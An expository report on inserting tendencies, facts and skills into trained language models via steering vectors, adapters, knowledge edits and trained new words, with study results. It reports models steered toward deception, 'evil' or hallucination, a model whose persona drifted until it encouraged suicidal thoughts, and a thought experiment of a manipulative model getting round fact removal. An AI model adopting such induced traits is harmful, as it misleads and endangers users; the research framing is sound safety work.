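# Inserting behaviours, facts and skills into trained language models without retraining

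## What it means to insert something into a trained model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, usually train it further to follow instructions, and then leave its stored numbers unchanged. People who later want to make it more careful, change a fact it has learned, or teach it a new task can train it again, but this costs money and can disrupt what already worked. They can instead add something directly to the trained model: a list of numbers added to its internal activity, a small change to its stored numbers, or a change that somebody produced by training another model. In this report, the *insert* is what they add, and the *target model* is the model that receives it.

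How well insertion works depends on what is added. A change of manner is often easy to insert. A single fact can also be inserted, though with weaknesses, and practical skills have transferred only partly or under narrow conditions.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. Training sets the model's *weights*, which are numbers that stay the same whatever the text. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes with those weights while it processes a particular text.

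Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting what it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because the layers build up the stream by addition, a researcher can add a vector partway up the stack, and the later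 layers will process it along with the rest.

The feed-forward block matters most for facts. It multiplies its input *x* by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function *g*, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(*x*) = *g*(*x* W_in) W_out = *n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …

Each column of W_in detects some pattern in the input, *n* measures how strongly the detector responds, and *w* is the row of W_out that the model then adds to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues relate this to looking up values in a memory by their keys. If facts are stored in such a memory, changing a stored value should change a fact. This idea underlies much of *knowledge editing*, which rewrites a fact by making a small, targeted change to the weights.

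*Fine-tuning* means continuing the training on new examples, usually updating every weight. Training an *adapter* takes fewer resources, because it trains only a small set of extra weights while the original ones stay frozen. The usual form comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, which trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

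The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and feed-forward blocks 14,336 wide, so each feed-forward matrix holds about 58.7 million weights. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for one of these matrices has 8 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 147,456 weights. A *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the activations to strengthen or weaken a tendency, has 4,096 numbers.

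Although they differ in size, these inserts have a common form. *Why Steering Works* (2026) starts from the basic operation in a layer, W*h* + *b*, where *h* is the incoming activation and *b* is a constant. A weight edit replaces W with W + *m*ΔW, LoRA replaces it with W + *m*BA, and a steering vector replaces *b* with *b* + *m*Δ*b*, where *m* sets the strength. The output then shifts by *m*ΔW*h*, *m*BA*h* or *m*Δ*b*, and only the last does not depend on *h*. A weight change can therefore have a large effect on a text about cakes and almost none on a text about tax law, while a steering vector shifts the output equally for both at the layer where it is added, though later layers may react differently. This is not much of a drawback when inserting a manner that should show everywhere, but it seems to be more of one when inserting a fact.

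### Degrees of "without retraining"

Methods described as "without retraining" require quite different amounts of work. A useful way to compare them is by where optimisation (the repeated adjustment of numbers to reduce an error) takes place.

Some methods involve no training. In steering, a researcher runs the target model on some example texts, records the activations, computes a vector from them by simple arithmetic and adds it to the model's activations whenever the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering deserves a place beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model, one that is local and can be reversed by no longer adding the vector.

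A heavier option is to optimise a small insert while the target model stays frozen. LoRA adapters work this way, and so do some methods called steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points to methods such as ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA, which train their interventions on an ordinary fine-tuning loss. Knowledge editing mostly belongs here too, since its methods compute a limited weight change that produces the new answer. However, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also counts methods that put nothing into the model's weights, and instead keep new facts in an outside store and retrieve them when a question comes in.

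A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs inserts for another network. The optimisation happens in advance, when the hypernetwork is trained. In *SKILL2STEER*, Li and Chen (2026) trained a generator of about 537 million parameters, first on some 170,000 documents describing skills and then on examples of expert behaviour. Given a new document, the generator produces an insert of 2.36 million numbers in one pass, and the target model's weights never change.

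The optimisation can also happen in a *donor model*, one that already has the behaviour or skill. Researchers train the donor, isolate what the training changed and copy that change into the target model, often as a *task vector*, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) trains the donor on successful worked examples in one subject area, then inserts the resulting skill vector into a model for another area, where only raw documents are available. This approach still involves training, but it doesn't require worked examples for the new area.

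Ordinary fine-tuning is the baseline for all of these methods, but the boundary between it and them is not sharp. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on many generated documents that take a chosen fact for granted. The training used 40,000 such documents plus 40,000 ordinary web texts, and the result was stored in a LoRA adapter while the original weights stayed frozen. Apart from where the result is stored, a training run over 80,000 documents is still retraining, so it makes more sense as the standard for lighter methods to meet than as one of them.

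### Tendencies, facts and skills

A *behavioural tendency*, such as flattery or a formal style, is a disposition that shows across many topics. For example, a model made more cautious hedges, warns of risks and suggests seeing a doctor, both when asked about medicine and when asked about ladders. No single answer is the right one, and the change is a matter of degree.

A fact has a right answer, or at least an intended one. Slocum and colleagues use the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, where the usual figure is 350°F. A false fact is a convenient test because a model that gives it must have got it from the insert. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) lists the claims that accompanied this one, which include using butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

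A *skill* is a procedure that the model can carry out correctly on many new cases, usually over several steps. For example, to operate an unfamiliar booking system with its own commands, the model must choose a command, fill in the details, interpret the result, and try something else if the command fails, all for a request that appeared in no example. The skill includes facts (what the commands are called) and tendencies (checking before deleting). An insert that supplied only the habit of checking might well raise the model's score on a test of the system without supplying the skill.

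### Why alignment researchers want such tools

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and changing a model directly gives them a form of control that does not depend on training alone. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss steering models, editing them and removing hazardous knowledge as ways to gain such control. They cite evidence that current fine-tuning makes mostly shallow changes, so others may easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They expect editing knowledge or a capability to be harder than deleting it, and warn that knowledge and capabilities may both belong to large, overlapping mechanisms that are difficult to isolate. Slocum and colleagues want to control what a model takes to be true, which they think could become a powerful tool for safety.

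Ripa argued in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023) that control over facts would not be enough. Ripa imagines developers who want to stop a chatbot from telling people where to find poisonous mushrooms. They compile the species, Latin names, habitats and regions, then edit the model until each association leads to something random and useless. This works as a toy problem, but the edits remove information and leave any goal the model has unchanged. A manipulative model could still exaggerate the health benefits of wild fungi, or tell a user who distrusts the government that the authorities have secretly eradicated the poisonous kinds. It could also regain the facts if a user pasted a document about mushrooms into the conversation. Ripa also doubts that anyone could list every relevant association, and a single one left unedited might be enough for a leak.

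This is a thought experiment and was not tested on a real model. The conspiracy theory is the weaker part because it requires a model that already aims to mislead, whereas the pasted document works with any model that can use text in its prompt. A weaker version of the argument therefore applies even to a chatbot with no meaningful goals. Removing a fact from its weights does not remove its ability to use that fact if the fact is in the prompt. Ripa recommends extending editing to actions and goals, and testing edited models as agents in simulated environments. This would shift the focus from facts towards tendencies and skills.

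### Yardsticks

Knowledge editing has the most settled measures. In the definitions that Ren and colleagues use, *reliability* is the share of edited prompts on which the changed model gives the new answer, such as 450°F for the baking temperature of a cake. *Generalisation* is the same share for rewordings of those prompts. *Locality* is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edit leaves the model's answer unchanged. Because locality is measured against the old answer rather than the truth, giving the same wrong boiling point for ethanol before and after the edit counts as a success.

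*Portability* covers questions that depend on the edited fact without restating it. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the measure because several earlier studies had tested generalisation only on sentences reworded by back translation. A model can pass that test after learning little more than a phrase. In an example from *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a model edited to name a different president of the United States should also change its answer about the president's party. For the cake example, Slocum and colleagues ask the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature.

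*General ability* is everything the model could do before the insert that is unrelated to it. Ren and colleagues check it with mathematical reasoning. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) adds tests of common sense, science and instruction following, and also checks whether the edited model answers when it should abstain. An insert can preserve locality but still damage general ability. For example, a model may keep its old answers to a few hundred short questions but fail to carry out a long calculation correctly.

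These measures need some adapting for the other kinds of content. For a cautious manner, reliability means how much more often or more strongly the manner appears, and good locality would mean that the model still converts miles to kilometres without adding a warning. For the booking system, reliability can only be judged on new requests, because the model might have memorised the original examples.

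Skills also need two controls that are mostly unnecessary for facts, an insert made from the wrong document and a random direction of the same size. If an insert made from the booking system's manual raises the success rate, one made from an unrelated program's manual should raise it less. Li and Chen ran this comparison on a model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. The model got 46.6% of answers exactly right with an insert made from the correct skill document, and 47.9% with one made from a document in another field. On a set of 600 questions, random directions of the same size gave 37.3% and 40.2% in two runs, against 40.5% with no insert. The trained direction therefore mattered, but the document's content did not. Li and Chen conclude that the insert carried a general habit of searching first and then answering briefly. They limit the finding to one family of tasks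 and one base model, but the same comparison between correct, wrong and random inserts would suit almost any claim to have inserted a skill.

The other control is to check whether the target model already had the ability. *Elicitation* means bringing out an ability that is present rather than adding a new one. A low score before training does not distinguish the two cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical in the model's behaviour before training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate the two by what a model can practically produce within a finite number of attempts. They note that some behaviour is too rare to show in a single attempt but appears under repeated sampling.

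To check whether an insert created an ability, a researcher can give the unmodified model the same tasks many times. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a hundred attempts and 95% in three hundred. An insert that lifts the rate to 60% makes the model far more useful, but the model already had the ability and now succeeds more often. The result depends on the number of attempts, so a researcher has to report that number. The test shows little where guessing is easy, as in multiple choice, and more where success takes ten correct commands in a row. Inventing the software tool for the experiment also helps, since no training text can have described it, although habits from similar tools may still carry over.

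## Adding a tendency or a new word as a single vector

The smallest inserts are single vectors. A steering vector is added to the model's activations, and another kind of vector is added to its vocabulary as the embedding of a new word. Neither changes the existing weights.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) sets out a widely used recipe for making a steering vector. It starts with questions that have two possible answers, one showing the tendency and the other its opposite. In one question, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asked whether it consents. Answer A is yes, the *corrigible* answer, which is expected of a model that lets people correct or change it. Answer B is no. The researcher makes two prompts from each question,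 identical except that one ends with A and the other with B.

The researcher then runs the model on all the prompts and records the activation *h* at one layer, at the position of the final letter. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector:

*v* = (mean of *h* over prompts that show the tendency) − (mean of *h* over prompts that do not)

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the activation at that layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

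*h* → *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the tendency.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose *h* averages (2.0, 1.0) over the prompts with the corrigible answer and (0.5, 1.0) over the others. Then *v* = (1.5, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both groups, as it would be if it represented the topic of the questions. With α = 2, an activation of (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.2 + 3.0, 0.7 + 0) = (3.2, 0.7). The first number is now well above 2.0, its average over the prompts with the corrigible answer. A large α can therefore push the model into states it rarely reaches by itself, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made the text worse.

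The subtraction removes only what appears equally in both groups. If the corrigible answer were always A, *v* would also contain the difference between the letters A and B, which has nothing to do with corrigibility.

The effect also depends on the layer where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and measured the effect on 50 questions they had not used to calculate the vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. The layer-13 vector also worked when added at many other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model may already have used the relevant information.

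The tests covered seven tendencies. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the vector was added and fell to 0.45 when it was subtracted. The vectors also changed free-text answers, even though they were made from single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions. This is better evidence of a tendency than the multiple-choice scores, because a vector that merely favoured certain letters would not change free-text answers in this way. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

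### From a pair of words to a written description

The method grew out of a simpler one, activation addition. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting activations, whereas earlier researchers had searched for such vectors by optimisation. For example, they ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. The vector changed GPT-2-XL's completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

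A single completion proves little, so they also tested a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained words about weddings, against about 2% without the vector. On text from ordinary web pages, the vector improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings and left its predictions of other sentences about as good as before, which is a form of locality.

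Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds, so that the effects of particular wordings average out. They report that the one-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their method still needs a set of suitable questions for each tendency.

Chen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025 with *persona vectors*. Their pipeline needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model turns the description into instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions that should get different answers under the two sets of instructions. One question for the trait "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

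Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow this procedure with 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, giving 100 responses for each persona. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discard responses that score too low on either. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining response, then subtract the mean for the opposite instruction from the mean for the trait. They rescale the resulting vector so that a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as a typical activation at that layer. This makes strengths comparable between models whose activations differ in size.

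Here the target model writes the examples itself, so the procedure fails if the model will not show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits from two models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write anything when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left one of the two groups of examples empty. When they took an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, the trait appeared, and the remaining refusals were in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a trait, because the model may only have learned not to show the trait on request.

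### Monitoring a trait and limiting drift

A steering vector can also measure a tendency. Multiplying an activation by the vector, number by number, and adding the products shows how far the activation points in the vector's direction. If the vector has length 1, the result is called the projection. In the two-number example, the projection of (0.2, 0.7) is 0.2, and after steering it is 3.2. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with each token of a response about hacking a friend's account. The similarity was positive for "I cannot help" and negative for the words that described the hacking.

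In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used projections to follow whole conversations. They had three models act out 275 roles, such as a gamer or an oracle, and recorded the average activation for each role. To get a direction for each model, they subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour as an assistant. The projection on this direction stayed high when users asked for code or practical instructions, and fell when they disclosed strong emotions or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. In a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the projection fell over several turns and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

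They limited the drift with *activation capping*, which changes an activation only if its projection leaves the normal range. With a lower limit of 1.0 in the two-number example, (0.2, 0.7) becomes (1.0, 0.7), while (1.4, 0.7) stays the same. Capping reduced harmful and bizarre responses without reducing the models' capabilities. Unlike ordinary steering, it leaves activations unchanged most of the time, so it seems better suited to a tendency that the model already has and sometimes loses.

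Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors during training, to stop fine-tuning from changing a model's character. They wanted to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. Their method, *preventive steering*, adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains and stops adding it afterwards.

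In the two-number example, suppose ordinary fine-tuning on the bad examples changes the weights until the first number rises from 0.2 to 3.2. If the researchers instead add (3.0, 0) throughout training, the first number is already 3.2, so there is no error for the weights to correct. When they remove the vector after training, the number returns to 0.2.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) independently tested preventive steering with an evil vector and four sets of bad examples, on code, law, medicine and security. When the model learned by imitating the examples, steering was very effective at preventing broad misalignment, and the answers stayed coherent. It also made the model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, which a legitimate customer might want. In reinforcement learning, it could stop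 the model from learning the task at all, probably because the model learns from its own attempts and the vector makes them worse.

A related method uses a written instruction instead of a vector. During training, Kaczér and colleagues replaced the model's usual instructions with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents this as the simpler option because it only requires changing the prompt. The instruction worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters and less well on one with 7 billion. The best method overall instead mixed in ordinary training examples that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do.

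### Moving the vector into the weights

Steering is easy to reverse, but it requires software that can alter activations while the model runs. The direct way to make the change permanent is to store α*v* in the layer as a constant, but the layer still adds the same vector for every text.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the vector *v* to find the parts of the model that already produce the tendency, and changes the weights of those parts. The parts are attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) and single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each part multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. For each part, *Steer2Edit* calculates the cosine *g* between *v* and the part's output for an average input. A cosine of 1 means that the output normally points in the direction of *v*, −1 means that it points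 in the opposite direction, and 0 means that it is unrelated to *v*.

The change to the weights is then

ΔW = λ *u* *k*ᵀ, where *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖ and *k* = Wᵀ*v*/‖Wᵀ*v*‖

The vector *u* restricts the change in the output to the direction of *v*. The vector *k* determines which inputs bring the change about, and λ sets its size:

λ = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − ρ*a*, 0) / (ρ(1 − *a*))

Here ρ and *a* are settings that keep the edit small and limit it to a few parts. With ρ = 1 and *a* = 0.5, a part with *g* = 0.8 gets λ = 0.6, a part with *g* = −0.8 gets λ = −0.6, and a part with *g* = 0.3 stays unchanged.

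Substituting *k* into the first formula shows that a part that used to write an amount *s* in the direction of *v* for some input now writes *s*(1 + λ/‖Wᵀ*u*‖). With ‖Wᵀ*u*‖ = 1, the first part in the example writes 1.6 times as much as before and the second 0.4 times as much. Steer2Edit therefore scales existing contributions up or down, but it cannot create one in a part that never writes in the direction of *v*.

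Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods, including contrastive activation addition, at equal performance on unrelated tests. Steer2Edit beat the best of them by 17.2% at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, by 9.8% at preferring true answers, and by 12.2% at shortening the model's reasoning. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since they chose three settings for each model by searching on separate data. On Mistral 7B, contrastive activation addition did about as well as Steer2Edit at refusing harmful requests.

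Their tests of the individual design choices are more informative. In Llama 2 7B Chat, they replaced *k* with the average input, so the edit affected nearly every input. The model still refused about 88% of the harmful requests, but its average score in maths, coding and common sense was 21.75%, compared with 28% with the proper *k*. When they dropped the restriction to a few parts in Llama 3 8B, the score fell to zero. Much of the benefit seems to come from limiting where and when the edit acts.

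*Representation fine-tuning* also makes the push depend on the input, but it leaves the weights alone and acts on the activations. Atticus Geiger, one of its developers, describes it in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* as a vector plus a small low-rank adapter, which reads a little information from the activation and adds a little back:

*h* → *h* + *v* + B(A*h*)

Dropping the last term leaves a plain steering vector. Suppose the second number of *h* is high in texts about medicine, and the first number controls caution. An adapter could raise the first number in proportion to the second, which would make the model cautious about medicine but not about cakes. But the adapter has to be trained. With activations of 4,096 numbers and an adapter of rank 4, A, B and *v* together hold 36,864 numbers to optimise.

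Geiger also complains that researchers too rarely compare steering with fine-tuning or prompting. Prompts take little effort and work well, and Geiger had yet to see a setting where steering was clearly better. Steering might be better when a prompt is so crowded with instructions that it would help to move some of them elsewhere.

### Inserting a new word

Another way to shorten a crowded prompt is to give the model a new word that stands for a long instruction. A similar idea appeared earlier in image generation. In 2022, Gal and colleagues introduced *textual inversion*, which gives a frozen image generator a made-up word for something shown in three to five pictures, such as a particular mug. The method optimises only the word's embedding, until prompts containing the word produce pictures like the examples. Users can then ask for the mug on a beach or in the style of an oil painting.

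Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did the same with a language model, Gemma 3 4B. They froze all its weights and added one word to the vocabulary, whose embedding started as a copy of an unrelated existing word's. To ordinary questions they added the request "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new word. They paired responses that showed the concept, such as flattery, with responses typical of the unmodified model. Training adjusted the new embedding to make the first kind of response more probable, both in itself and relative to the second. It used 700 questions with three responses each.

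Unlike a steering vector, this insert enters at the bottom of the model and at one place in the text, and the attention blocks carry its influence to the tokens that follow. The model runs on ordinary software. A prompt without the new word gives exactly the same result as before, so locality is perfect for such prompts, but the tendency appears only when the prompt contains the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven concepts on 100 new questions. They measured the gap in scores between the model's normal answers and the training examples, and calculated what percentage of it the new word closed. For flattery, for instance, the normal answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the examples 8.5, so a score of 8.5 with the new word would count as 100%. The table also gives results for two replacements for the new word, which the model produced when asked what the word meant.

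| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The training method helped, since the average fell from 92% to 70% when Hewitt and colleagues only made the good responses more probable, without comparing them with the normal ones. They also tried putting ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead of training a word. On five of the concepts, this closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, but 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Trained words may therefore outperform examples mostly in small models.

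They then tested five less obvious concepts from AxBench, a set of tests for steering methods. One concept was references to islands. Asked how to get promoted, a model that follows it might describe the user as cut off from the promotion mainland. A single score from 0 to 2 combines whether the answer contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The model scored 1.89 with the new word for islands, 1.92 with a plain English description of the concept, and 0.4 with neither. With three of the other four new words, it scored close to or slightly above what it scored with the plain descriptions. With the fourth, about payments, it scored 1.54, compared with 1.72 for the description.

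A new word should work in many kinds of sentence, as real words do. Words trained only on "Give me a ~ answer" closed 75% of the gap when the request had a different form. Training on several forms, including negated ones such as "not a ~ answer", raised this to 96%, and also limiting the size of the embedding raised it to 105%. Requests that combined two new words were harder. Training on one form closed 52% of the gap and training on several closed 76%, but adding the size limit reduced this to 54%.

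### What the model reports about its new word

Hewitt and colleagues never trained the model on definitions of the new words, but it could often define them. It described the word for wrong answers as standing for "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can produce a plausible definition of anything, so they tested the descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the words, which they call *plug-in evaluation*. For the long descriptions in the table, they asked the model twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into one instruction.

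One suggested synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they have the same effect on models but look unrelated to people.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and the model gave its synonyms as "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and the model gave its synonyms as "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". In both cases, the model seems to have described the embedding's starting word more than its learned meaning. In ordinary English, we would also expect "a precise answer" to be shorter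 than usual.

The long descriptions are stronger evidence, but they have a similar problem. Gemini was given the model's complete answers, so it could detect a habit that the model never described. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like". The description for wrong answers called for random words and incomplete sentences. This is a cruder way to be wrong than the one in the training examples, which may be why the description overshot the target.

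### Adding a concept or pointing to one

If a vector only points to something the model has already learned, then adding a tendency is a form of elicitation. This is almost true by construction for persona vectors, because the method requires responses in which the model shows the trait. The target model or a closely related one must therefore already be able to show it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of these directions in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. The early copies cannot follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with the wallet. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of the first, main phase of training. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine with the final direction was only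 about 0.3. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, and two random directions with thousands of numbers would have a cosine near zero. The timing varied by trait, and humour had barely emerged by the end of the phase. The results were similar for a second model, Apertus 8B.

Two other findings are consistent with this. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, also steered the chat version. Lu and colleagues found their assistant direction in base models too, where it promoted helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Later training apparently selects and strengthens tendencies that the model first learned from ordinary text, and steering vectors act on the same directions.

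Turner and colleagues suggest that steering could still do more than prompting. They imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may be able to write eloquent mathematics, but no prompt would make it do so, because none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical. Adding a vector for eloquence while the model processes a mathematical text might work. This is still a hypothesis, and the vector would only combine two abilities the model already has.

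A trained word is a less clear case, because optimisation can find an embedding far from that of any existing word. Training the word leaves the model unchanged, so the model would always have responded to that embedding in the same way, but the embedding can add information. The mug's embedding records which mug it is, which the image generator did not know before, using shapes, colours and materials that the generator could already draw.

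Most of the concepts Hewitt and colleagues tested do not need even that much. Each of the seven in the table came from a short English instruction to a stronger model, such as to flatter the user as much as possible. The model's own descriptions recovered most of the effect, so these words seem to refer to concepts the model already had.

Their best candidate for a new concept is a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. English has no word for this property. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. Brevity explains part of the result, because 63% of the answers were also short, and short answers tended to be more probable. It doesn't explain all of it, because requests for answers that were both probable and full of numbers rarely produced short ones, and more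 of those answers were still probable than with examples (24% compared with 11%). The word may have captured a mixture of features of Gemini's style that Gemma had already learned. A clearer test would use a concept defined by an arbitrary rule, which no mixture of learned features could approximate.

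## Which tendencies steering can add, and at what cost

A model can show a tendency when asked to but still respond poorly to a steering vector for it. Panickssery and colleagues steered seven tendencies, too few to show much of a pattern. Later experiments covered dozens of behaviours, and steering failed on many of them. These experiments also measured side effects, because a vector strong enough to change a model's manner can make its text incoherent or its arithmetic worse.

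### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behaviours such as deception, persona archetypes such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style or format cues such as double spacing. They made the vectors with Chen and colleagues' method, using 200 examples per behaviour, and added them at layer 15.

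GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. For comparison, Bas and Novak gave the same Llama model a one-line description of who it was and then asked the question. The table gives the average trait scores.

| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
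| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Individual behaviours also varied more than the group averages suggest. Steering towards hallucination (making things up) scored over 60 points higher than prompting, while steering towards Marie Curie or a doctor scored 40 to 60 points lower.

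Steering also made the answers much less coherent and relevant. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT model. The steered model often abandoned the user's question and wrote only about the trait.

These costs depend on the strength of the vector. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the trait score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high strengths. The trait score probably fell because text that has broken down into repetition no longer expresses extraversion or any other trait. The averages for coherence and relevance cover all trials, so they may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

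For a vegan persona, steering vectors made from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those made from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text broke down. Bas and Novak suggest that ten examples are enough to find the direction and that a hundred or more reduce the noise in it.

### Does steering fail where knowledge is needed?

Bas and Novak conclude that steering shifts a model's dispositions but does not supply knowledge. They argue that neuroticism changes how a model says everything, whereas playing Marie Curie requires particular facts about her life, and adding a vector does not make the model use those facts.

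The steering score of 51.4 for public figures fits this account, but the 89.1 for prompting complicates it. Prompting used the same model, so the model already knew enough to play these people convincingly, and the vector failed to bring out that knowledge. The experiment did not test whether a vector could supply knowledge that the model lacks.

Other results fit the division between dispositions and knowledge less well. Writing in capital letters requires no knowledge of the world, yet steering handled it badly. Playing a pirate requires some vocabulary but little biographical knowledge. Bas and Novak's own search over strengths also produced a different ranking, in which persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Only the public figures did badly in both analyses. The choice of strength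 may explain the discrepancy, in which case the division depends partly on that choice.

The advantage on misaligned behaviours also needs a control. A strong enough push in almost any direction would produce irrelevant, incoherent text, which a judge may well count as hallucination. Bas and Novak report no test with random vectors of the same size, which would have shown how much of the 60-point rise came from the hallucination vector itself. They acknowledge that they used one model for steering, one layer and one judge, that other behaviours might respond better at other layers, and that the judge might prefer caricatures to subtle portrayals.

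Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) offer another explanation in their study of writing styles, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They used the same method to make 36 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tuned the strength separately for each trait and, unlike Bas and Novak, did the same for the layer. In both models, the ten most effective vectors included those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, a formal tone, an informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective included those for rhyme, screenplays, tweets, conditional sentences, third-person narration and a question-and-answer format.

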